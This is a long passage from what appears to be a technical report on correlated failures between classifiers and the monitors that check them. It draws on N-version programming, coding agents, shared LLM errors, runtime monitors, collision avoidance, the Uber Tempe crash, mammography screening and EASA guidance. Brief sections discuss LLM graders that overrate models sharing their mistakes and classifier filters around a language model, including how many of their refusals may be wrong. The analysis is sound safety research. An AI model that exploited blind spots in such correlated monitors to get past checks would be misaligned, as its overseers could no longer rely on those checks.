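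Voting still helped. The average failure rate for a vote among three programs was about 0.00004, about 17 times lower than for a single program, but it would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. They argued that the programming process had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

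Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA papers had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. Counting faults is not enough, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a method similar to UCLA's and also rejected independence. In that experiment, voting among three programs lowered the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

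The critics were right that short programs written by students can't show how strong the dependence would be in an industrial project, and Knight and Leveson had themselves limited their conclusion to the problem they tested. But anyone who multiplies failure rates to estimate how often programs fail together needs evidence that the failures are independent, and the critics didn't supply any.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

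Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software. They tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, there were 429 in which two or more programs failed on the same case, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

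Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. The gain is smaller than it looks because a single program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. About a third of the possible groups of three still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each. Voting therefore removed the unusual mistakes but often left the common one.

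### What trained classifiers share

For a trained classifier, t is the share of networks from the same training procedure that misclassify a case. Two networks trained with different random seeds fit the Eckhardt-Lee model closely, because the seeds are independent. Anything the two training runs share can make t high for some cases and low for others.

The most obvious shared cause is the training set. If it contains no snow-covered runways, every network trained on it must extrapolate to them. Wrong labels can be worse. If every network learns a wrong runway coordinate that affects 1% of the cases in operation, t is 1 for those cases, and adding more networks cannot bring the joint error rate below 1%. Shared labels may also explain why separately trained networks misclassified the same chest X-rays so consistently.

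Networks built from the same pretrained model can also inherit the same mistakes, even if engineers adapt them to the task with separate data. In operation, they may share a sensor such as a camera, and dirt on its lens changes the image for every detector and monitor that uses it.

A shared test set can also make a classifier and its check fail together, and it is easier to overlook. If engineers use the same test images to improve both, they will fix the mistakes those images reveal and leave the others in place. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this trade-off for ordinary programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

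### How similar the mistakes of language models are

Researchers can measure shared error on an unusually large scale in language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

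Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. An engineer who pairs the two most accurate models may therefore get less protection from the second than you would expect from their separate accuracies.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. A check that compares two answers misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and err independently, both are wrong on 4%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the check misses the error on 2.4% of all questions. It catches the error on the other 1.6% because the answers differ. With only two categories, such as "runway" and "not runway", two wrong answers always match.

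*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both parts in one measure. It divides the number of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one model is wrong. In the example, independent errors would give 2.4% divided by 36%, or about 7%. A higher figure for real models would mean that they are both wrong more often, or that they choose the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong.

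Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade the answers of others. The grading model counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The overestimate was especially large for models from the same company or family as the grader. The grading model also underestimated the accuracy of models better than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

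Wrong test labels can make models' errors look more dependent than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one study gave wrong answers to the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. Even if every model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. But on at least one question, the models agreed because the test was flawed.

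### Ways to make a check more independent

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) describes three ways to make classifiers err more independently: using different learning algorithms, reducing the overlap in their training data, and giving them different input features. The researchers combined all three but still reported only the experiments that came closest to independence.

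Training two detectors on separate data, labelled by different people, removes many of the data flaws they would otherwise share. A wrong coordinate in one team's labels doesn't affect the other team's detector. But both collections may lack the same rare conditions. If engineers split one collection in half instead of gathering a second, each detector also learns from less data and will probably make more mistakes.

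A second sensor protects against causes of failure that affect only the first. Sun glare, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that this argument covers physical failures of the sensors, not design mistakes in how the system processes their signals. A team working with radar data and a team working with images may still misunderstand the same requirement.

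Physical rules, such as limits on the runway's shape and movement between frames, don't depend on training examples. But a parallel taxiway can also satisfy these rules. If the detector mistakes the taxiway for the runway, the rules may not catch the error, even though they share no data or software with the detector.

A non-learned checker can use outside information to catch such a mistake. It could take the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, look up the runway's coordinates in a database and calculate where the runway should appear in the image. This would usually show that a box around the taxiway was in the wrong place. But the labels in LARD also come from recorded runway coordinates. If the checker used the same record and one coordinate were wrong, the detector would learn the wrong position and the checker would accept it.

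Running the same program again on a slightly different input can also help. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment on the Knight-Leveson programs in which the chance that a second attempt also failed ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. For a camera, the next frame provides a second attempt with almost no extra effort, but it won't correct a mistake that persists for the whole approach.

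Independence can also reduce safety elsewhere. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

### Human reviewers who defer to the machine

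A human reviewer has knowledge that no training set contains and can notice when a situation makes no sense. But some cases that are hard for a classifier are also hard for people. Haze that hides a runway from a camera may also hide it from the pilot. In the Knight-Leveson experiment, programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they didn't talk to each other.

A reviewer who sees the classifier's answer first may also accept it without examining the case, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of cases and a reviewer who examines every case afresh misses 10% of those mistakes. Wrong answers then get through on 0.5% of cases. If the same reviewer accepts the classifier's answer unexamined half the time, they miss 55% of the mistakes, and wrong answers get through on 2.75% of cases. The review then prevents half as many errors, even though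 the reviewer is as skilled as before.

A more accurate classifier may make this worse. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer can work for days without finding a mistake and has little reason to keep looking closely.

Reviewers can record their own answer before seeing the machine's. This removes the direct influence, but they have to examine every case in full, so the machine saves them little time. It also isn't an option when the machine is meant to guide someone who must act within seconds. Managers can at least measure deference to the machine by planting known mistakes among the ordinary cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. The planted mistakes have to resemble the machine's real ones, because absurd answers are easier to spot.

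### Measuring joint failure

Testers can run the classifier and the check on the same labelled cases and count how often the check accepts a wrong answer. The most useful figure is the miss rate, the share of the classifier's mistakes that the check accepts. Multiplying the miss rate by the classifier's error rate gives the joint failure rate, which is the residual hazard for a run-time monitor.

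The check's miss rate has to be measured on the inputs the classifier gets wrong. In the example with hard images, the second detector is wrong on 5% of all images but on 34% of the images that the first detector gets wrong. A monitor that accepts or rejects outputs shouldn't be independent of the classifier's mistakes, because it would then do no better than rejecting outputs at random. It also isn't enough for several monitors to reject different images, as the nearly additive gains of the three runway monitors showed.

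A small sample of mistakes can reveal strong dependence. If the two detectors were independent, the second would be wrong on an average of one in 20 of the first detector's mistakes, and it would be wrong on four or more of the 20 less than 2% of the time. At the rate in the example, it would be wrong on about seven.

Showing that a miss rate is low takes much more data. If the check catches all f of the classifier's mistakes in a test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/f on the miss rate. Testers therefore need about 300 labelled mistakes, all caught, to support a miss rate below 1%. A classifier with a 5% error rate makes that many in about 6,000 cases, but one with a 0.1% error rate needs about 300,000. The mistakes also have to come from largely unrelated images.

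Testers would need just as many cases to bound the joint failure rate directly, so adding a check doesn't reduce the testing. This testing is feasible for modest targets. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 trials without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. They report that the software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor went through such a test.

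Testers can collect mistakes faster by concentrating on difficult conditions, such as low sun or worn runway markings. They then have to calculate the miss rate separately for each condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in real flights. Otherwise the difficult conditions will count too heavily in the overall miss rate.

Engineers who have trained several networks can also estimate joint failure by counting pairs, as Lockfisch and colleagues did to measure agreement. If 7 of 10 networks misclassify an image, the chance that two picked at random are both wrong is 42/90, or 47%. The average of this chance over all test images estimates the joint failure rate for a typical pair. A particular pair may do better or worse. In the Knight-Leveson experiment, some votes among three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

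The choice of measure can also hide the problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes "redundancy effectiveness", which is the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Applying this calculation to the average failure rates in the Knight-Leveson experiment gives about 94%, because voting lowered the rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, and with independent failures it would have fallen to 0.000001. The vote still failed about 40 times as often as it would have with independent failures, and in a safety-critical system those remaining failures matter more than the share of the improvement achieved.

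Aviation's target failure rates are too low to confirm by testing, and this applies to joint failure too. Suppose two components each fail once in 10,000 hours. Testers could support either figure by running the component for about 30,000 hours without a failure. If the components fail independently, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, but testing that rate directly would take about 300 million hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such low rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

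## Using a checked classifier inside a safety-critical system

Since testing cannot show that a classifier and its check almost never fail together, engineers try to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the classifier. The learned component proposes actions, and a much simpler component, whose behaviour engineers can prove correct, stops the dangerous ones. How well this works depends mostly on what the simpler component can observe.

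### Propose, check and take over

In a doer-checker design, one component (the doer) proposes an action and another (the checker) accepts or rejects it. The Simplex design adds a second controller that can run the system alone. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a run-time monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism that switches between the two controllers. A typical cycle has four steps:

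1. Sensors measure the state of the vehicle and its surroundings.
2. The learned controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor calculates where that action would lead, and whether the safe controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If it could, the vehicle carries out the proposal. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary truck at 20 m/s. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 m, to stop. If the monitor runs every 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the car can travel another 8 m before braking begins. The safe controller therefore has to take over when the truck is still 37 m away, whatever the learned controller outputs.

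To show that the car stops in time, engineers have to verify the distance measurement, the calculation, the switch and the brakes, but not the learned controller. If many labels in its training set were wrong, the safe controller would take over more often, but the car would still stop in time.

### Three conditions

This argument holds only if the system can observe the dangerous state without the classifier. If the distance to the truck comes from radar, a mistake by the camera's classifier can't hide the truck. If the distance comes from the camera network, the braking calculation may be correct but start from a wrong distance. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later components use. They recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail.

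*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic nearby. The risk is the probability that the aircraft will come too close to a vehicle within a certain number of steps. This depends on the vehicles' true positions, but a monitor has only the perceived ones, so even the best possible monitor is sometimes wrong. The paper's monitor is deliberately cautious. It learns a range for each probability and uses the values that give the highest risk. For example, if the chance that a vehicle will roll onto the runway is between 5% and 20%, it uses 20%. This protects the aircraft only if the range contains the true value.

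The check must also finish in time for the system to act on the result. The time available has to cover noticing the danger, running the check, switching to the fallback and completing it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

The fallback must be safe in every state where it might start. The same survey points out that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person, so no single response is always safe. An aircraft three miles from the runway can normally abandon its landing and climb away safely, but doing this after touchdown, with little runway left, could be more dangerous than staying on the ground. Engineers must either provide several fallbacks and a rule for choosing among them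 or keep the system where its one fallback works, as the 37 m limit does for the car.

A good monitor can increase total harm if its fallback is risky. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1% of cases, and a monitor rejects 90% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. The monitor rejects 5.85% of all cases and lets through wrong answers on 0.1%. If each use of the fallback does a fifth as much harm as an undetected error, the total harm is equivalent to undetected errors on 1.27% of cases, compared with 1% without the monitor. The monitor reduces harm here only if each use of the fallback does less than about 15% as much harm as an undetected error.

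### Collision avoidance with a table of known errors

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, meets these conditions unusually well. It gives one of five instructions: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the best instruction in a set of tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables take up over 2 GB, which is too much for older aircraft computers, but 45 neural networks can approximate them in about 3 MB. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explains that each network covers one combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

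A network can give a wrong instruction, perhaps a turn towards the other aircraft. But engineers have the table, so they know the right answer for every entry before the aircraft takes off. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used this in a hybrid design, which Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, summarise as follows:

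1. Divide the possible encounters into boxes, using the values in the table as boundaries.
2. For each box, use a verification program to check whether every instruction the network could give there is consistent with the table.
3. Store the table's entries for all boxes where the program can't confirm this. These entries form the "safety net".
4. In flight, search the safety net first. If the current encounter is in a stored box, use the stored instruction. Otherwise use the network.

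The 2021 study covered only one value of the time to loss of separation and one speed for each aircraft, but this still produced 304,000 boxes. In its two best designs, the networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The stored entries needed only 162 kB and 39 kB, but the networks needed 122 MB and 218 MB.

Christensen and colleagues built a new version for two simplified public systems, one that recommends turns and one that recommends climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every entry in the tables and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong.

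| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in a recent flight computer with 512 MB of memory, while a version that used only tables would need at least 4 GiB. On a desktop processor, each answer took less than 50 microseconds on average. Aircraft computers are slower, but the system needs only one answer per second.

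Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is normally a mistake, but here the data contains every case the system has to answer, so memorising it all would be ideal. They also kept the best of five training runs, which would normally make the measured error rate too low, but they had tested the chosen networks on every case, so the measured rate is accurate. A worse network would only need more stored corrections. The design also doesn't reduce availability, because it replaces each wrong answer with the right one and leaves the right answers unchanged.

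The guarantee covers only the points in the table. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point, while the original tables interpolate between points. The table for turns has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The 2021 design checked whole regions instead of single points, but for a much smaller set of encounters.

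A full-scale system would also be much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the table that one network covers. If the networks were still wrong on 0.35% of them, each part would need 4.2 million corrections. Even in the compact format they propose, which uses 13 bytes per correction, the corrections for 40 parts would take up about 2.2 GB. Further compression might reduce this, but their results don't show that the complete system would fit.

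The table could be wrong, and the safety net would then reproduce its mistakes. The system also relies on the positions that aircraft broadcast, so a wrong position would make both the table and the network give a wrong answer. But an ordinary perception error can't hide the other aircraft, because neither component has to recognise it in an image.

### Why a camera is different

Engineers can't build a comparable table for a camera, because they can't list every possible image, let alone record which ones contain a pedestrian. They could store the images they know a detector gets wrong, but a camera will almost never produce exactly the same image twice.

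Other sensors can help, such as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They can show that an object is present and how fast it is moving, but they are less useful for telling whether the object is a person about to step into the road. In the dark or in a crowd, the system may have no independent way to confirm that a pedestrian is present.

One solution is to make the car avoid every solid object in its path, whatever the classifier calls it. The monitor then needs only position and speed, which it can measure without the classifier. But a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag or cloud of steam could cause a rear-end collision, so engineers add filters against false alarms.

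### The cost of waiting for confirmation

A common filter accepts a detection only if it appears in several consecutive frames. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in each frame with probability 0.9, independently of the other frames, and the car brakes after three consecutive detections. The probability that it brakes at the third frame is 0.9³, or about 73%. At ten frames a second, the third frame comes 0.2 s after the first. In about 5% of cases, the car still hasn't braked after six frames.

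A car moving at 30 m/s travels 6 m during even the shortest wait, 0.2 s. If it brakes at 7 m/s² and would have stopped just short of the pedestrian without the filter, it is still moving at √(2 × 7 × 6), or about 9 m/s, when it reaches them.

In return, the filter removes many false alarms. The table compares three rules over three independent frames, assuming the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1% of frames.

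| Rule | Chance of accepting a real pedestrian | Chance of accepting a false one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detection | 99.9% | 3.0% |
| At least two detections | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| Three detections | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two out of three seems a much better compromise here than requiring all three, and the car can sometimes brake after two frames. But errors in consecutive frames are not independent. A shadow may look like a person in every frame, and the filter would then let the false alarm through. Dark clothing may also cause the detector to miss a pedestrian in every frame. If the detector gave the same result in every frame, the filter would delay braking for real pedestrians without removing any false alarms.

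### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed what the system recorded:

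| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
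| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

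The changing classifications were so harmful because the system predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its category, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the category changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, so it kept predicting that the woman would stand still or move along the next lane, though she was walking across the road. A simpler program that tracked her position and ignored the labels might well have predicted that she would enter the car's path.

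The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for the rate of change of deceleration. Based on the recorded speeds, the car would have needed roughly 42 m to stop within these limits, but it was about 22 m from her. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, it could have stopped in time if the system had predicted her path a little over two seconds before impact.

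The filter against false alarms then added a delay. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system didn't warn the operator when the delay began.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have made little difference. If the permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, the system would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. Without the delay, it would have done the same thing a second earlier. If the car had instead immediately braked as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit at roughly 30 to 35 mph, not 39 mph. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from the start, it would have hit at below 20 mph.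 These are rough estimates from the recorded speeds, but they suggest that the restrictions on braking did more harm than the delay alone.

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against their growing inattention. It also cited as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

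Uber had also switched off an independent check, the Volvo's own emergency braking, whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about 43 to 44 mph, at the top of the range for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking.

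After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also reactivated Volvo's braking system and put a second person in the car. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### A classifier that leaves doubtful scans to radiologists

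In medicine, the check can take minutes instead of fractions of a second. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a classifier in Germany's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each scan independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

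The classifier labels scans "normal" when it classifies them as such with high confidence, and leaves doubtful ones unlabelled for the radiologists to judge. If a radiologist judges a scan normal that the classifier rated highly suspicious, a safety-net alert prompts them to look again. Radiologists therefore form an opinion before seeing the alert, which should reduce automation bias, although they can see the "normal" labels from the start.

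The study followed 463,094 women prospectively, and at least one radiologist used the classifier for 260,739 of them. With the classifier, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The alert appeared for 3,959 scans and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so it may account for most of the improvement.

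The classifier also labelled some abnormal scans as normal. Radiologists sent some of these to the conference anyway, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. If the classifier had made the final decision on scans it labelled normal, the programme would have missed those cancers at that screening.

Radiologists chose when to use the classifier, so the two groups of scans may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments didn't remove. The study also couldn't count cancers that both the radiologists and the classifier missed, because those become known only if the women are diagnosed later.

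### Classifiers around a language model

Developers of large language models also use trained classifiers as filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that blocks exchanges about highly dangerous subjects, such as certain weapons. One classifier examines every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second classifier, which uses more computation and makes the decision. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic, while the 2025 version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It also reports that the new design needs about one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline that uses a single classifier for every exchange.

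The refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes. In a million exchanges, a rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals. If only 50 of the exchanges were dangerous, at least 450 of those refusals would be wrong. When dangerous exchanges are this rare, most of a filter's refusals can be wrong even if it refuses very few exchanges.

With two stages, the system refuses a harmless exchange only if both classifiers make a mistake, but it accepts a dangerous one if either does. If each missed 5% of dangerous exchanges independently, the system would miss nearly 10%. The first classifier therefore needs a low threshold for flagging exchanges, so that it rarely misses a dangerous one, and the second can correct most of the false alarms.

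### What carries over from one system to another

The table compares the four kinds of system on the three conditions.

| System | Source that doesn't depend on the classifier | Time for the check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Broadcast positions and a table of right answers | Up to about a second | The table's answer |
| Pedestrian detection | Other sensors, which may not show what the object is | Tenths of a second | Braking, which can be dangerous in traffic |
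| Breast screening | Radiologists, who look at the same scan | Minutes or days | Another reading or more tests |
| Language-model filter | Usually none | Seconds at most | Refusal |

A table of known errors works for any classifier whose inputs engineers can list completely, but not for images, scans or text. Independent observation is the hardest condition to transfer to other systems. Radiologists don't depend on the classifier's training set, but they look at the same scan, so both miss a tumour that doesn't show up on it. When two classifiers check a language model, the second judges the same text as the first and may have learned from similar examples.

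Extra time helps only if someone uses it to get new information. A radiologist can order an ultrasound or compare earlier scans, while a driver with one second can do little except brake or steer. Engineers can sometimes gain time by slowing the system down. Halving a car's speed doubles the time it takes to reach an obstacle and cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

Fallbacks also differ in how often a system can reasonably use them. Refusing to answer a question rarely causes immediate physical harm, so a language-model filter can reject doubtful cases more freely than a car can brake for them. But refusal can still be harmful, for example if a doctor needs information about a poison. In breast screening, sending every doubtful scan for more tests also does harm, because an unnecessary recall causes anxiety and sometimes leads to a biopsy.

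### Updating failure estimates in service

Conditions in service differ from those in the test set, so engineers have to keep revising their estimates of how often a component fails. One way to collect data for these estimates is to run the component in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but its answers don't affect the system. Engineers can then compare its answers with what turned out to be true.

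A single failure rate for all conditions can be badly misleading. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. If a component has failed f times in n trials in one situation, a standard form of their estimate is

expected failure rate = (f + 1) / (n + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

With no data, the expected failure rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. Both change as evidence accumulates.

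Suppose a pedestrian detector has failed in 50 of 10,000 trials in dry weather and 2 of 20 in rain. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, but the separate estimates are 0.5% for dry weather and 13.6% for rain, with an uncertainty of 0.09 for rain. If the car will spend 30% of its time in rain, the expected failure rate is about 4.4%, more than eight times the overall rate. If the detector then fails in 4 of another 100 trials in rain, the estimate for rain falls to 5.7% and the expected rate to about 2.1%.

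The system may not always identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain, Herd and colleagues count a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. They tested the method on a detector trained on driving images and report that it revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that were not visible from a single failure rate.

The method assumes that the failure rate within each situation is roughly constant and that the trials are exchangeable, so a thousand frames from one rainy drive shouldn't count as a thousand trials. Finer divisions make a constant rate more plausible but leave less data in each situation. Three two-valued conditions give eight situations, and ten give 1,024. As with test results, engineers can divide the data only by conditions they have recorded.

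The biggest practical problem is noticing failures. After a landing, engineers can use the aircraft's recorded position to calculate where the runway was in each image. But if a car's classifier fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, there may be no sign that anything went wrong. If engineers notice only half of the failures, their estimate of the failure rate will be about half the true rate, however much data they collect. They therefore need to review a random sample of the outputs that the monitor accepted, as well as those it rejected.

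Retraining makes the earlier evidence less relevant, because some answers can get worse even if overall accuracy improves. Engineers can run both versions on the stored inputs to see where their answers differ, then test the new version in shadow mode before it replaces the old one.

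## What aviation, road-vehicle and medical rules require

Before a classifier goes into an aircraft, a car or a medical device, its developer usually has to convince another party that it is safe enough. That party may be an authority that approves the product or a customer who expects it to follow an industry standard. The rules differ in what the developer has to show about the training data, tests on independent data, and monitoring in operation.

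Regulations, standards and guidance differ in legal force. Regulations are binding, while standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Guidance explains what an authority expects, but a developer may propose another way to satisfy the law.

### What EASA expects of the data

Engineers can trace each line of conventional aviation software to a requirement, but they can't do this for the weights of a neural network. EASA therefore asks for evidence about the data and the training process. It calls this approach learning assurance and sets out the objectives in its 2024 concept paper, a guidance document.

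The developer first writes quality requirements for the data and its labels, then shows that both meet them, even if another company produced the labels. EASA lists errors to look for, such as annotators' mistakes, bias from relying on a single source, and errors that people or programs introduce when they remove supposed outliers. An example of the last is Brodley and Friedl's filter, which removed nearly all the days with fires from their bush-fire data.

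The developer must also be able to trace the data back to its source and reproduce every processing step. If someone found a wrong runway coordinate in LARD, the developer could use this traceability to identify the images it had affected.

To check for missing examples, EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues has limits on six measurements of position and attitude. If engineers divide each measurement into four ranges, they get 4⁶ = 4,096 boxes, and 14,000 images would average about 3.4 per box. With ten ranges each, they get a million boxes, at least 98.6% of which would be empty. The same training set can therefore seem to cover the domain fairly well or hardly at all, depending on how finely the engineers divide it.

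The boxes also cover only what engineers can measure. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image. It cites the MLEAP research project, which found that assessing completeness requires several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement.

### Separate test data and guaranteed bounds

EASA requires separate sets for training, validation and testing. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no items with the other two. Taken literally, this rule allows near-duplicates, so developers need to set stricter requirements of their own. EASA expects more independence for more critical applications. It also warns that developers who change the data or the training after a poor test result may need a new test set.

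Another objective is a generalisation bound, which is a limit on the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. EASA gives an example based on the VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of cases that a type of model can divide into two categories in every possible way. With n training examples, the gap has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being smaller than

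√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For a simple model with d = 100, 14,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 12.5 million examples. Neural networks generally have much larger VC dimensions, and EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for them unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. For now, the developer can instead calculate a bound from a large test set, as with the rule of three.

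### Two objectives on stability

EASA's objective LM-11 directly addresses dependence on training examples. Under it, the company seeking approval "should provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms." EASA explains that instability can come from changes to the training set, such as "replacement of data points, additive noise or labelling errors", or from other sources, such as the random starting weights. EASA's concept is close to the algorithmic stability that Bousquet and Elisseeff defined, but EASA does not require a particular value of β.

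Objective LM-12 concerns the stability of the finished model when its inputs change slightly in operation, for example because of sensor noise. A classifier can be stable in this way and still depend on a single training example. On the line of A and B examples, the classifier gives the same answer for the case at 5.5 as long as noise moves the case by less than 0.5, but removing the A at 4 from the training set changes that answer.

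EASA doesn't set a limit for either kind of stability. The developer chooses the measures and the acceptable levels, because these generally depend on how the system will be used. The choice of measure can determine whether a system passes. If a developer allowed a loss of 3 percentage points in accuracy, the CIFAR-100 networks that Feldman and Zhang retrained without a few influential images would pass on average accuracy but fail badly on the test images that had depended on the removed ones.

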